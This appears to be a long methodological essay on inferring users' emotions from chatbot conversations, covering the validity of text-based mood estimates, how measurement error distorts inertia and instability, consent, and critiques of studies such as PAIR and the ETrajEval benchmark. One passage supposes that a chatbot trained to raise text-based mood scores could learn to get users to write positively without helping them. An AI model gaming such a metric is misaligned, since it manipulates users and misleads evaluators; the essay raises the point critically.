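Users' reports that a chatbot understands them may not show that its estimates of their emotions are accurate. In Quan's study, participants rated how well the companion had understood them, and 96% of the ratings were 5 or higher out of 7. These ratings had almost no correlation with the size of the model's errors (−0.014 for valence, 0.029 for arousal and 0.101 for dominance). The ratings varied so little that a strong correlation would have been hard to find, but participants also never saw the model's estimates. They said they felt understood because the companion asked questions and acknowledged their feelings before giving advice.

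Participants also changed how they wrote. Their opening descriptions shrank by about 3.4% a day, or more than a third over the two weeks. Nine of the 19 said they adapted their wording or approach to the way the companion responded. One softened her language because the companion exaggerated her feelings, and another began spelling out her emotions because it underestimated them. A third explained, "I'm just trying to vent. I'm not actually mad."

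If a user learns to write more mildly, distress measured from their text will appear to fall over time even if they feel the same. Shorter messages also leave less to analyse, although PAIR's valence estimates did not become less accurate over the two weeks. *A Formative Study of Brief Affective Text* (2026) analysed an extreme case, students' notes about their concerns with a median length of three words. Adding the language of the notes explained at most 3.7% more of the variance in the measures it was meant to predict.

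### Telling people apart, or following one person

All of PAIR's correlations pool the sessions of all 19 participants. A model could therefore do well by learning that one person is usually cheerful and another usually miserable, without detecting the day-to-day changes in each person's mood that a measure of dynamics must capture.

Quan does not report a within-person correlation, but we can estimate a plausible range. Suppose stable differences between people account for a third of the variance in both the self-ratings and the model's estimates. If each person's average estimate correlated perfectly with their average self-rating, the pooled valence correlation of 0.669 would imply a within-person correlation of about 0.50. If the averages correlated at only 0.40, the within-person correlation would be about 0.80. A value near 0.50 is a real possibility, because the model could have picked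 up each person's usual level from the initial interview and the nightly summaries.

The dataset for SemEval-2026 Task 2, part of an annual competition for language-processing systems, contains short essays or lists of feeling words that American service-industry workers wrote over several years. The workers rated their own valence and arousal each time, so a model's estimates can be checked directly against their ratings. Noor, Latif and colleagues (2026), in *From Affect Prediction to Affect Forecasting*, trained a model on 1,680 of these entries and tested it on another 1,737. The within-person correlation between its estimates and the workers' ratings was 0.594 for valence and 0.429 for arousal. A model that used only the text did nearly as well, at 0.576 and 0.407.

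Noor and colleagues also tested a method that uses no text and averages the person's last three ratings. For valence, its between-person correlation was 0.835, higher than that of any text model they tested, but its within-person correlation was −0.088. A validation study that reported only a pooled correlation could therefore give a good score to a method that cannot track changes in a person's mood.

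A within-person correlation of 0.594 means that the estimates account for about 35% of the variation in people's ratings over time. Some of the rest is error in the ratings. If random error makes up 27% of the variance in self-ratings, as one estimate in the previous section suggested, even a perfect measure of a person's feelings would correlate with their ratings at only about 0.85. Text can therefore be useful for comparing large groups, but it is a rough guide to how a single user feels on a single evening. The errors also distort measures of inertia and instability more than averages, as the next section explains.

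### Expressed and felt emotion

A model can correctly identify the emotion in a message and still be wrong about the writer's feelings, because people don't write down everything they feel. Expressed emotion, which a reader would find in the text, can differ from felt emotion, which the writer would report. Many training datasets contain only expressed emotion. *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (2025), which tested emotion detection in many languages, defines its target as the emotion that most people believe the speaker might have felt.

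In 2019, Ethan Kross and colleagues found no reliable relationship between the emotion words in people's Facebook posts and how those people said they felt in experience-sampling surveys, although human judges who read the posts did better. In 2020, Jessie Sun and colleagues found that counts of emotion words in recordings of everyday speech also did not track what people reported feeling. Both studies are stronger evidence against using word lists to infer feelings than against using text in general.

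*What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) tested newer models on 273 unscripted monologues rated by both the speakers and outside observers. It measured agreement with a statistic that works like a correlation but also penalises differences in average and spread. For valence, models given transcripts scored above 0.6 against the observers' ratings but only about 0.3 against the speakers' own. For arousal, a model given the audio scored 0.48 against the observers and 0.03 against the speakers. The observers agreed with the speakers only modestly on valence (0.35) and not at all on arousal (−0.18), so matching observers more closely would not make the models agree well with speakers.

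The models did much better on monologues about things that mattered to the speaker. For the monologues rated most personally significant, one language model's agreement on valence reached 0.8, while agreement was close to zero at the lowest levels of significance. The same model had also rated the significance, so it may have given higher ratings to monologues that were easier for it to interpret. If the pattern holds, text-based estimates will be most accurate when users write about things that matter to them and least accurate when they make routine requests, such as asking for a recipe. An evaluator who scores both kinds of message in the same way could mistake a change in topic for a change in mood.

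A chatbot can also influence the words an evaluator later scores. Ye and colleagues randomly assigned 45 students to a general chatbot, a website, or a chatbot that coached them in mindfulness skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment for people who struggle to regulate their emotions. On the 0–10 text score described above, students' messages became 4.28 points more positive with the coaching chatbot and 1.59 points more positive with the general one. Students also reported their mood by choosing one of five emojis, but the changes in these reports did not differ significantly between the groups.

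The study was small, and five emojis may be too coarse to detect a modest difference in mood. But coaching exercises could easily lead people to write more positive sentences without making them feel better. A developer who trained a chatbot to improve text scores might end up with one that is good at getting users to say positive things.

### Why repeated answers can agree and still be wrong

A language model may rate the same message differently when it reads it again. Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026), in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, measured how often the difference matters. They split 15 Polish call-centre conversations into 552 segments and gave the audio and transcripts to GPT-4o audio, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model scored every segment four times on measures of emotion, engagement, style of thinking and other states.

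The researchers then calculated the reliability of each measure, counting it as error when a model gave different answers about the same segment. Only 31 of the 213 measures met their criteria. These models are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent, but that needs to be tested.

Averaging several runs reduces this inconsistency. If half the variance in a single score is noise from the model, the average of four runs has a reliability of 0.8. Krzemińska and colleagues therefore conclude that some measures are too unstable for a chatbot to act on during a conversation but still useful for later analysis of many conversations.

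An estimate is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Consistency and averaging don't guarantee this. The word list would give Dana's message the same wrong rating, 6.6, every time. If a model always misses her sarcasm, averaging a thousand runs would give a precise estimate that is still wrong.

Krzemińska and colleagues also compare the three models with one another, much as psychologists check whether two questionnaires for the same trait give similar results. Agreement between models is somewhat better evidence of validity than agreement between runs of one model. But language models are trained on much of the same text, so several could misread a message in the same way. They could also agree perfectly about the emotion a message expresses and all be wrong about what the writer feels. Testing validity requires a measure from outside the models, and the obvious choice for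 felt emotion is the user's own rating of the same moment.

### The present mood and the next one

The SemEval-2026 task also asked teams to forecast how a person's ratings would change by their next entry. Text was useful for estimating current feelings. Hryhoryeva and colleagues' system, which used GPT-5, ranked first overall among 25 teams. Its correlations were 0.667 for valence and 0.554 for arousal, on a score that combines within-person and between-person accuracy.

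Using text made the forecasts worse. Predictions from a simple formula that used only the person's last rating had a correlation with the actual change of 0.615 for valence and 0.670 for arousal. When the organisers added a numerical summary of the text, the correlations fell to 0.430 and 0.405. The winning forecaster used no text and reached 0.675 and 0.683. Noor and colleagues found the same pattern and concluded that forecasting depends mainly on a person's recent emotional trajectory.

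I think this conclusion gives the trajectory too much credit. The change is the next rating minus the current one, so a high current rating makes a fall more likely, even if feelings don't carry over at all. If φ is the correlation between neighbouring ratings and the ratings have a stable mean and variance, the correlation between the current rating and the coming change is:

−√[(1 − φ)/2]

When φ is zero, the formula gives −0.71. A forecaster that predicts a fall after every high rating and a rise after every low one would therefore score 0.71 on people whose moods were completely unpredictable. In the SemEval data, the pooled correlations between neighbouring ratings were 0.337 for valence and 0.239 for arousal, for which the formula gives forecasting scores of 0.58 and 0.62. The simple method achieved similar scores. Most of its success comes from extreme ratings being followed by more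 ordinary ones.

The forecasting test also had only 46 people, so a correlation of 0.615 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.40 to 0.77. The winner's lead over the simple formula could easily be chance. Adding text made forecasts worse by a larger margin, though this may partly be because the models had so few entries to learn from.

In a chatbot study, a user's last message can give a rough idea of how they feel as they leave the conversation. It is a poor predictor of how they will feel the next morning, so the evaluator still needs to take a reading then.

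### Language, irony and role-play

A model that infers feelings accurately in one population may not do so in another. *Looking for Affect in Spontaneous Finnish Speech through Linguistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the way people express and perceive emotion in speech depends on their language and culture. If a model treats plain, unemotional wording as a sign of low mood, it will rate users from a culture that favours understatement as unhappier than they are. Comparing each user with themselves over time removes this bias if it stays constant, but it can change if a bilingual user switches to their first language when upset.

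Irony and exaggeration can make users seem happier or unhappier than they are. "Great" can mean the opposite, and someone who writes "I'm literally dying" may be laughing. Language models can use the rest of a conversation to work out what the user means, but a short message may not provide enough context. These errors are also unlikely to be random. If someone becomes more sarcastic when they are unhappy, a method that takes sarcasm literally will be least accurate at those times.

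Feelings are even harder to infer from role-play, which is a common use of companion apps. A user who writes "I will never forgive you" as a betrayed knight may be enjoying the story, or may be using the character to say something true about their own life. The words alone may not show which. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companions, judged that emotional states are only weakly expressed in text and that existing classifiers are too limited for detailed tracking over time. It used emoji mood reports and standard questionnaires instead. An evaluator with only logs could exclude conversations that are clearly fiction, but this would remove many of the most devoted users.

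### Consent to having feelings inferred

Someone who agrees to let a company store their chats has not necessarily agreed to let it keep a daily record of their moods. An inference can reveal things that the person chose not to say. Fourteen of PAIR's 19 participants described occasions when it identified a feeling, or the reason for one, that they had not put into words. They generally welcomed this, but they had joined a study of emotional support. Someone who asked a general assistant for help with a resignation letter might not want it to infer their feelings.

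But telling people about the analysis may change what they write. Krzemińska and colleagues cite research in which people who knew a system was analysing them stopped responding spontaneously and adjusted how they communicated. In *Emotionally Aware Moderation* (2025), a system showed people the emotions that software had detected in their messages. Just over half liked the idea, but some said the results did not match their feelings. The researchers thought participants might have begun to express emotions more directly in response.

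Asking for consent can lead users to change what they write because they know it is being measured, but this doesn't justify monitoring them secretly. An evaluator can reduce the effect by asking well before the measurement period and by not showing users a score after every message. People who refuse may also differ from those who agree, so the results might not apply to all users.

Quan recommends that a companion chatbot let users see and correct what it has stored about them, and that it keep their own statements separate from its interpretations. Users should also be able to limit how long it keeps this information and where it uses it. For example, a user might let it remember a conflict at work but only use it in conversations about work. These proposals are about a chatbot's memory, but they also suit evaluations. An evaluator who only needs to compare groups could delete individual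 mood estimates after the analysis, and should keep them away from teams that decide what to sell users or when to send notifications.

The evaluator could also ask a smaller group of volunteers to rate their feelings at random times and around their chats. Those ratings would show how accurate the text estimates are for this chatbot and its users, and whether the accuracy changes as people get used to the chatbot. To compare two versions of the chatbot, the evaluator would need such a group for each, because the estimates may be more accurate for one version than the other.

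## What happens to inertia and instability when they are computed from text

An evaluator who has only chat logs could estimate the valence of each message and put the estimates into the usual formulas. The average would be fairly accurate if the errors go in both directions and cancel out. But inertia and instability depend on how each estimate compares with the one before, so the same errors can still distort them. Krzemińska and colleagues point out that developers of adaptive systems tend to assume that changes in a score reflect changes in the user, and rarely test whether those changes come from the measurement.

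### Random error lowers inertia and raises instability

Suppose each text estimate is the person's true feeling plus a random error that is unrelated to the feeling or to the errors in other messages. These errors don't affect the covariance between neighbouring readings, but they do increase the variance. Since φ is the covariance divided by the variance, it shrinks:

observed φ = reliability × true φ

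Schuurman, Houtveen and Hamaker (2015), in *Incorporating measurement error in n = 1 psychological autoregressive modeling*, give the same formula in terms of the share of variance that is error. Instability grows, because every change from one reading to the next contains two errors:

observed MSSD = true MSSD + 2 × error variance

The valence estimates in Quan's study of PAIR correlated at 0.669 with users' self-ratings. If we assume for illustration that the self-ratings contain no error, the reliability of the estimates is 0.669², or about 0.45. If the variance of the true feelings is 1, the variance of the estimates is 2.23, of which 1.23 is error. A true φ of 0.5 would then appear as about 0.22 and a true MSSD of 1.0 as about 3.5, so someone whose feelings carry over moderately would look erratic.

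However, the within-person correlation is the one that matters here, and for PAIR it could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.80 (see the previous section). The table shows the same calculation for both ends of that range and for 0.594, the value Noor and colleagues measured in workers' essays.

| Correlation with true feelings | Reliability | A true φ of 0.5 appears as | A true MSSD of 1.0 appears as |
|---|---|---|---|
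| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 2.1 |
| 0.669 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 3.5 |
| 0.594 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 4.7 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 7.0 |

Self-ratings contain error, so these figures somewhat overstate the distortion. If 27% of the variance in self-ratings is error, a correlation of 0.669 implies a reliability of about 0.61 for the text estimates. The true φ of 0.5 would then appear as 0.31, and the MSSD as 2.3.

The result for instability also depends on how widely the model spreads its estimates. A model trained to minimise squared error keeps its estimates close to the average when a message is ambiguous. In the main example, the squared error is smallest when the model shrinks each estimate's distance from the average to 45% of what it was. Observed φ stays at 0.22 because rescaling doesn't affect it, but observed MSSD falls from 3.5 to about 0.7, so instability looks lower than it really is. An evaluator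 therefore can't know whether text makes instability look too high or too low without comparing the spread of the estimates with the spread of self-ratings.

### Errors that last for several messages

Errors in a conversation are unlikely to be independent. If the error in one message has a correlation of ρ with the error in the next, observed inertia is a weighted average of the two kinds of carry-over:

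observed φ = reliability × true φ + (1 − reliability) × ρ

With a reliability of 0.45 and a ρ of 0.8, a true φ of 0.5 appears as 0.67. Someone whose feelings don't carry over at all appears to have a φ of 0.44.

One cause is a topic that lasts for several turns. If Dana spends eight messages describing a murder mystery she loved, a word list will give low scores to "murder", "body" and "blood", and her scores will look like a long spell of unhappiness even though she is enjoying herself.

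A model that reads earlier messages as context can also carry a mistake forward. PAIR's estimate after each conversation drew on its estimate from before it, so one misreading could affect both. Hryhoryeva and colleagues tested a method in which a model's own recent ratings gradually replaced the person's ratings as examples. It did slightly worse than using fixed examples (a correlation of 0.637 for valence, against 0.647), and they suspected that errors were accumulating.

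Giving a model the user's history can still improve its estimates. In one example from the same study, a person rated their valence as 2 out of 4 on four occasions. A model without that person's history estimated 4, 4, 2 and 4, while a model with the history estimated 2 every time. The second model's estimates correctly showed no instability. But that model might also keep estimating 2 after the person's mood had changed, which would make them look more stable than they are.

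Users may also echo the chatbot's tone. If a companion is relentlessly cheerful, Dana may reply cheerfully throughout the conversation, whatever her mood. The steadiness of her messages would then come from the chatbot.

Each kind of error has a different effect:

| Error in the text estimates | Variability | Instability | Inertia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same error in every message | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
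| Compression towards the middle | Lower | Lower | Unchanged |
| Independent random error | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| Error that lasts several messages | Higher | Higher, but by less | Higher if the errors last longer than the feelings do |

### Film characters and Facebook posts

Researchers were computing emotion dynamics from text before language-model chatbots became popular. In *Emotion Dynamics in Movie Dialogues*, Hipson and Mohammad (2021) introduced a set of measures called utterance emotion dynamics and applied them to 2,687 main characters from 1,123 film scripts. They scored each character's words with the NRC valence, arousal and dominance lexicon and took a rolling average over ten words. They called the range where a character's scores usually fall the home base, and measured how far the scores moved outside it and how quickly they returned.

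Some of the results are plausible. The least variable character was Data, the android from *Star Trek*, and Jack in *The Shining*, who loses his sanity, was more variable than his wife Wendy. But screenwriters choose a character's words to convey emotion to an audience, and there are no self-ratings to compare the scores with. The results can't show whether the method would work on people who don't state their feelings.

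The recovery rate has another problem when applied to chats, because it divides the distance from home base by the number of words it takes to get back. Someone who writes long messages will seem to recover more slowly than someone who writes short ones. In Quan's study, participants wrote about 4.3% less per turn each day, which adds up to more than 40% over two weeks. If they had taken the same number of turns to recover throughout, their recovery rate in words would still have risen by about three-quarters.

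*Predicting Depression From Language-Based Emotion Dynamics* (Seabrook, Kern and colleagues, 2018) tested whether instability in people's posts was related to depression. The researchers' app collected posts from 29 Facebook users and 49 Twitter users, counted the share of positive and negative words in each post and gave participants a standard depression questionnaire. On Facebook, people whose use of negative words was more unstable were more depressed, with a correlation of 0.44 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.69). The link remained when the researchers controlled for either the average share of negative words or its variability.

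On Twitter, instability had no significant link with depression. People whose use of negative words showed less variability were more depressed, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Seabrook and colleagues suggest that people use Twitter more to discuss politics and world events, so a wide range of negative language there may be a healthy response to the news.

I would not rely on either result. The study tested six measures of emotional language on each platform. Only one was significant on each, and it was not the same one. The Facebook participants posted only about 19 updates each, over an average of nearly six months.

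The instability score also depended on when people posted, because it gave more weight to changes between posts that were close together to allow for irregular gaps. The share of negative words can't change by more than 1 from one post to the next, so an ordinary MSSD can't exceed 1, but one Twitter user had an adjusted score of 38. Timing can therefore dominate the measure. More depressed Facebook users also tended to leave shorter gaps between posts, and this correlation (−0.61) was stronger than the one between depression and instability. Some of the apparent link between depression and unstable language may therefore come from the timing of posts.

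### What averaging can recover

Another way to deal with noisy text is to average many messages and plot the result over time, which researchers call an emotion arc. *The Emotion Dynamics of Literary Novels* (2024) cites work by Teodorescu and Mohammad in which arcs based on word lists correlated above 0.9 with the true arc of a text when each point averaged at least 100 words. The same lists do much worse on single messages. But the true arc represented the emotion in the text, so a close match doesn't show that an arc follows the writer's feelings.

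Averaging works well for slow changes. In the main example, suppose a user's usual level drops by one point between March and June. If we compare one message from each month, random variation in the difference has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, which would hide the drop. If we compare averages of 20 consecutive messages from each month, the standard deviation falls to about 0.6. Dana's gradual decline from 60 to 57 would be harder to detect because it is small, but averages over hundreds of messages from many users might show it.

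Averaging mood scores across messages removes most of the short-term change that an evaluator needs to study recovery. An upset that lowers someone's mood by two points for three messages lowers a 20-message average by only 0.3. The average Facebook user in Seabrook and colleagues' study took about seven weeks to write 100 words. If each point on that person's emotional arc covered 100 words, the arc would show almost nothing about how they got over a quarrel.

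Rolling averages also create inertia. Two neighbouring ten-word averages share nine of their words, so even averages of random scores would have a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.9. A single very negative word stays in the average for ten steps. Hipson and Mohammad found that characters' departures from home base lasted about nine scored words on average, and some of that duration must come from the smoothing. To calculate φ, an evaluator should use averages that don't overlap and interpret the result as carry-over from one block of messages to the next.

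### Two chatbots whose users feel the same

Errors that differ between chatbots damage an evaluation most, because random assignment can't remove them. In the trial by Ye and colleagues, text scores rose more with one chatbot than with the other, although changes in self-reported mood didn't differ significantly.

A similar difference could arise in inertia and instability. Suppose one companion asks users to describe their day, while another gives brisk advice and gets replies half as long. Users of both have the same true inertia (φ = 0.5) and instability (MSSD = 1.0). If the measurement error comes from having few words to score, halving the words doubles the error variance.

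| | Companion that invites long replies | Companion that gets short replies |
|---|---|---|
| True φ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| φ from text | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| True MSSD | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| MSSD from text | 3.5 | 5.9 |

The second companion has only made its users write less, but it appears to have made their emotions less persistent and much less stable. A larger trial would make this false result look more convincing.

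The bias can also change during a study. The participant who felt that PAIR exaggerated her feelings later noticed that it described them in calmer terms. If a system learns from users' corrections, its estimates for the same message may be milder in the second week than in the first. An evaluator should use a separate, fixed model to score all the messages at the end of the study.

Comparing a chatbot with no chatbot is harder still, because the control group writes no messages to score. Participants could keep a diary instead, but people write differently in a diary than they do to a chatbot, and keeping one may affect how they feel.

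### Correcting the estimates

The most useful remedy is the group of volunteers proposed in the previous section, drawn at random from every arm of the trial. If they rate their feelings just before sending some of their messages, the evaluator can work out, for each chatbot, how reliably the text estimates track each person's feelings over time.

If the errors are independent, dividing the observed φ by the reliability gives the true φ, which here is 0.22 / 0.45, or about 0.5. The accuracy of this correction depends on the reliability estimate. With 100 independent pairs of ratings and text estimates, a correlation of 0.669 has a 95% interval from about 0.54 to 0.77, so the corrected φ could be between about 0.38 and 0.76. Some volunteers should also rate two or more consecutive messages, because the evaluator can't tell from one rating per conversation whether errors carry over to the next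 message. Extra ratings may change a conversation by interrupting it, so the evaluator should request them in only a few randomly chosen conversations.

Another option is to model measurement error explicitly. In a model described by Schuurman and colleagues, a hidden feeling follows an AR(1) process and each reading is that feeling plus random noise. The model can separate the two because feelings carry over from one reading to the next and noise does not. In the main example, the correlation is 0.22 between readings one step apart and 0.11 between readings two steps apart. Dividing the second by the first gives the true φ of 0.5. If φ were 0.22 and there were no measurement error, the correlation two steps apart would be only 0.05.

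This method needs a lot of data. With 100 readings from one person, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.1, too large to distinguish 0.11 from 0.05, so an evaluator would need to pool data from many users. The method also fails when φ is zero, because it then cannot separate feelings from noise. Schuurman and colleagues found in simulations that Bayesian estimation, which can combine the data with prior information, worked better than the standard alternative for series of realistic length.

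The model also defines measurement error as anything that doesn't carry over to the next reading. It therefore treats real irritation that lasts one message as noise and a misreading that lasts eight messages as feeling. The model can't distinguish Dana's murder mystery from a bad mood, so it can't replace self-ratings.

Before comparing two chatbots, the evaluator should test whether the text estimates work equally well for both. For each chatbot, the evaluator should check whether the estimates are too high or too low on average, how much they change when the self-ratings change, and how large and persistent the errors are. The evaluator should also score the same user messages with and without the chatbot's replies. If the scores change a lot, they may reflect the chatbot's tone as well as the user's.

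A test that finds no significant difference is weak evidence of equal reliability unless the sample is large. If reliability is 0.40 for one chatbot and 0.50 for the other, a true φ of 0.5 will appear as 0.20 and 0.25, which could easily be mistaken for a small effect of the chatbot. The estimates would correlate with true feelings at 0.63 and 0.71, and an evaluator would need about 850 independent pairs of ratings and estimates per chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With that many self-ratings, it may be simpler to use them alone to compare the chatbots' effects on average mood.

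## Emotion turn by turn, in real chats and with simulated users

Researchers have tracked emotion through conversations by estimating it from the text, both in real users' chat logs and in tests where a language model plays the user. Real logs contain what people wrote, but researchers can't control the conversations. With a simulated user, they can set up a situation and repeat it for every chatbot, but the simulated user may not behave like a person.

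### Companion chats shared on Reddit

For *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) collected screenshots of companion-app chats that people posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. They transcribed more than 30,000 of these chats with a language model that can read images, then used a classifier to score each message for eight emotions.

The chatbots' replies tracked the users' emotions. When a user's message scored one point higher for joy, the chatbot's reply scored 0.33 points higher on average. The figure was 0.17 for sadness and 0.11 for anger. Chatbots also expressed more joy, optimism and sadness than users, and less anger and disgust.

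Chu and colleagues conclude that chatbots both mirror and amplify emotions. But they measured the chatbot's replies to strongly emotional messages against its own average, which shows that the replies were more emotional than usual, not that they were more emotional than the user's messages. Figures of 0.33 and below look more like weak mirroring than amplification, although random error in the classifier would make the link seem weaker than it is. There is better evidence that chatbots lean towards positive emotion.

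People tend to share chats that are funny or shocking. In this collection, 27% of the dialogues contained a message that a moderation tool scored as extremely harmful, which is unlikely to be typical of companion apps. The screenshots are also short, with a median of five turns across both speakers, too few per user to estimate inertia.

The study also measured how chatbots respond to users' emotions, but an evaluator needs to know how users' emotions change after the chatbot responds. A chatbot that mirrors sadness might prolong it, or might make the user feel understood and help the sadness pass. To begin to tell these effects apart, an analyst would have to predict each user message from the chatbot's last reply and the user's previous message.

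### Emotional cues in ChatGPT logs

Alongside their randomised trial, Phang and colleagues used automated classifiers to check more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for 25 cues, such as a user expressing loneliness or seeking support, or the chatbot using a pet name. Users had not chosen to share these conversations, and no person read them.

They looked most closely at about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most of these users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, but a few triggered them in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would hide this small group, which may be the one a chatbot affects most.

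Phang and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the daily share of each user's conversations that contained a given cue. Most lines were flat or sloped down, but a small number of users showed more cues over time. Researchers can't tell from the logs whether the chatbot or events in those users' lives caused the increase.

The classifiers gave each conversation one yes-or-no answer for each cue, so none of this measures a change of mood within a chat. Someone who arrives lonely and leaves cheerful could get the same answer for loneliness as someone who does the reverse. Cues also have more chances to appear in long conversations. A company with this kind of access could instead score every user message and compare the first few with the last few, still without anyone reading them.

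### Good and bad answers in a writing task

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding dynamic emotional valence in GenAI interactions*, studied users' reactions to individual responses. They asked 46 undergraduates to complete an academic writing task with an AI assistant and analysed 886 sequences, each with the student's valence before the AI's response, the quality of the response and the student's valence afterwards. Three experts rated each response as low, medium or high quality, and a classifier labelled the student's valence as negative, neutral or positive.

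The researchers used a questionnaire to measure emotional stability, a personality trait, and analysed less stable and more stable students separately. In the less stable group, students who had been neutral turned negative after 88% of low-quality responses and positive after 88% of high-quality ones. The more stable students reacted less strongly.

These effects are probably too large to be changes in feeling alone. The classifier's labels partly describe what students thought of the response. In the published examples, an instruction not to use machine learning because the research isn't meant to predict anything is labeled negative, and a request to explain a solution in another way is labeled positive. The classifier also used interviews held after the task, when students already knew how it had turned out.

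Luo and colleagues did not assign response quality at random either. A confusing request is likely to get a worse response and to come from a student who is already getting frustrated. The study gives good reason to think bad answers annoy people, but it can't show how long the annoyance lasts after they close the chat.

### A transition matrix from a crisis line

The writing study used a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. Its transition matrix lists the probability of moving from each state to every other.

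Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EMPATH*, calculated one from 2,478 real conversations on Crisis Text Line, where volunteers support people in distress by text message. All the texters identified as Black and were discussing grief. A small language model gave each message one of 37 emotion labels, which the researchers grouped by valence.

| Texter's current message | Next is negative | Next is neutral | Next is positive |
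|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 84.1% | 1.0% | 14.9% |
| Neutral | 40.5% | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| Positive | 32.2% | 3.4% | 64.5% |

If these probabilities stayed the same, a run of negative messages would last 1/(1 − 0.841), or about six messages, on average. We can also estimate inertia, φ, from the matrix. In a two-state chain, φ is the sum of the two probabilities of staying in the same state, minus 1. If we ignore the rare neutral messages, φ is 0.841 + 0.645 − 1, or about 0.49.

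Some of that carry-over may come from the labelling. The model read earlier messages when it labelled each new one, so it could carry its own mistakes forward. Gong and colleagues chose this method because it produced more coherent sequences, although labels made without that context were slightly more accurate for single messages.

The probabilities also can't have stayed the same throughout the conversations. A chain with this matrix would eventually be in a positive state about 31% of the time, whatever state it started in. But 91% of conversations began negative and 71% ended positive, so texters must have become more likely to move to a positive state near the end. Gratitude counts as a positive emotion, so some of them may just have been saying thank you, and an evaluator who measures recovery by the last message could mistake that for relief.

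The researchers sorted individual conversations into five types of trajectory, from early resolution to distress that never resolved, and each type made up about a fifth.

### ETrajEval: a simulated user and three scores

In *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories*, Tan, Xiong and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of model to simulated users. Their benchmark, ETrajEval, has 328 distressing situations and 1,152 disturbance events that can make them worse. In one example, an overwhelmed project manager receives a harsh email from a colleague at turn 21. The simulated user sees the email, but the chatbot has to work out from the user's next message that something has happened.

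The researchers tested 18 language models in 118 of these situations, with GPT-4o playing the user for 40 turns. They told each model which emotion-regulation strategy to use, such as helping the user reinterpret the problem. Another model then scored the valence of each user message from 0 to 1.

ETrajEval summarises each dialogue with three scores. Baseline Emotional Level is the average valence. Emotional Trajectory Volatility (ETV) measures the balance of upward and downward moves. Emotional Centroid Position compares the average state before a move with the average state after it.

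Tan and colleagues define ETV using the transition matrix:

ETV = Σ ω(i) × (e(j) − e(i)) × (m(i,j) − m(j,i))

The sum covers every pair of states in which j is more positive than i. Here e is the value of a state, m(i,j) is the probability of moving from i to j, and ω is a weight that is larger for lower states. As an example, we can apply the formula to the crisis-line matrix, giving the three states values of 0, 0.5 and 1 and using a weight of 1 minus the value of the lower state.

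| Pair of states | Weight | Distance | Upward minus downward probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative and neutral | 1 | 0.5 | 0.010 − 0.405 = −0.395 | −0.198 |
| Negative and positive | 1 | 1 | 0.149 − 0.322 = −0.173 | −0.173 |
| Neutral and positive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.414 − 0.034 = 0.380 | 0.095 |

Most conversations began negative and ended positive, yet the total is −0.28, which suggests that texters' emotions got worse. The score is negative because the formula ignores how often each state occurs. Moves between negative and neutral contribute the most, although the chain would be in the neutral state only about 2% of the time.

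### Why this "volatility" is not instability

Instability (MSSD) counts a rise and a fall of the same size equally, and a high value is usually a bad sign. ETV adds upward moves and subtracts downward ones, so a higher score is supposed to be better. Someone who read "volatility" in the usual sense would rank the models in the wrong order.

The scores that Tan and colleagues report come from a simpler formula, because valence estimates on a continuous scale rarely repeat exactly and so don't fill a transition matrix. With s(t) as the valence at turn t and T as the number of moves, it is:

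ETV = Σ (1 − s(t−1)) × (s(t) − s(t−1)) / T

This version weights each move by one minus the valence where it starts, whereas the original uses one minus the lower of the two valences. Suppose a user's valence rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and then falls back to 0.2. Before dividing by T, the rise adds 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48. The original formula would subtract the same amount for the fall, but this version subtracts only 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12. The chatbot therefore gains 0.36 even though the user ends up where they started.

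Some algebra shows that this happens with every swing. The simpler formula is equal to:

ETV = [(1 − s(0))² − (1 − s(T))²] / 2T + MSSD / 2

The first part depends only on the first and last readings. The second part is half the instability, so for a given start and end, larger swings produce a higher score. The following two invented users start at 0.2, end at 0.6 and have the same average after the first reading.

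| | Steady user | Swinging user |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 |
| Average after the first reading | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| MSSD | 0.010 | 0.185 |
| ETV | 0.065 | 0.153 |

The chatbot whose user's mood swings gets more than twice the score. In a 40-turn dialogue, the first part of the formula, which measures overall improvement, can't exceed 0.0125, even if the user goes from complete misery to complete happiness. The published English scores run from about 16 to 23. If they are on the same 0–100 scale as the published averages, overall improvement contributes at most 1.25 points, and the rest is half the MSSD. A high score may therefore mostly show that the simulated user's valence changed a lot from turn to turn, although Tan and colleagues interpret it as rapid and stable recovery.

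The centroid adds little. Its coordinates are the average of all readings except the last and the average of all readings except the first. Subtracting the first average from the second cancels the middle readings and leaves (s(T) − s(0))/T. The researchers treat this difference as a measure of consistency, but it would be the same for the steady user and the swinging user.

I would therefore use only the average from this benchmark, and add an ordinary MSSD and a direct measure of how long users take to recover from each disturbance. In English, the averages ranged from 34 for Mistral-3.2-24B to 49 for Kimi K2, and models built for role-play did no better than general ones. Newer models have replaced most of those tested, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

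### The causal adjustment and the check against people

Tan and colleagues worried that a stable trait, such as personality, could affect the user's emotion at every turn and make one state seem to cause the next. To remove this influence, they replaced the user's estimated emotion from the previous turn with eight possible emotions drawn at random from a bell curve. They asked the scoring model to judge the current message under each one and averaged the results.

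The centre of the bell curve starts negative and moves towards neutral during the conversation, because the researchers assume that effective support gradually calms people down. But the benchmark is meant to test whether the support is effective. The curve follows the same schedule for a good chatbot and a bad one, and doesn't move back down when a harsh email arrives at turn 21. If these hints influence the scoring model, the scores could show a change in mood even when the messages haven't changed.

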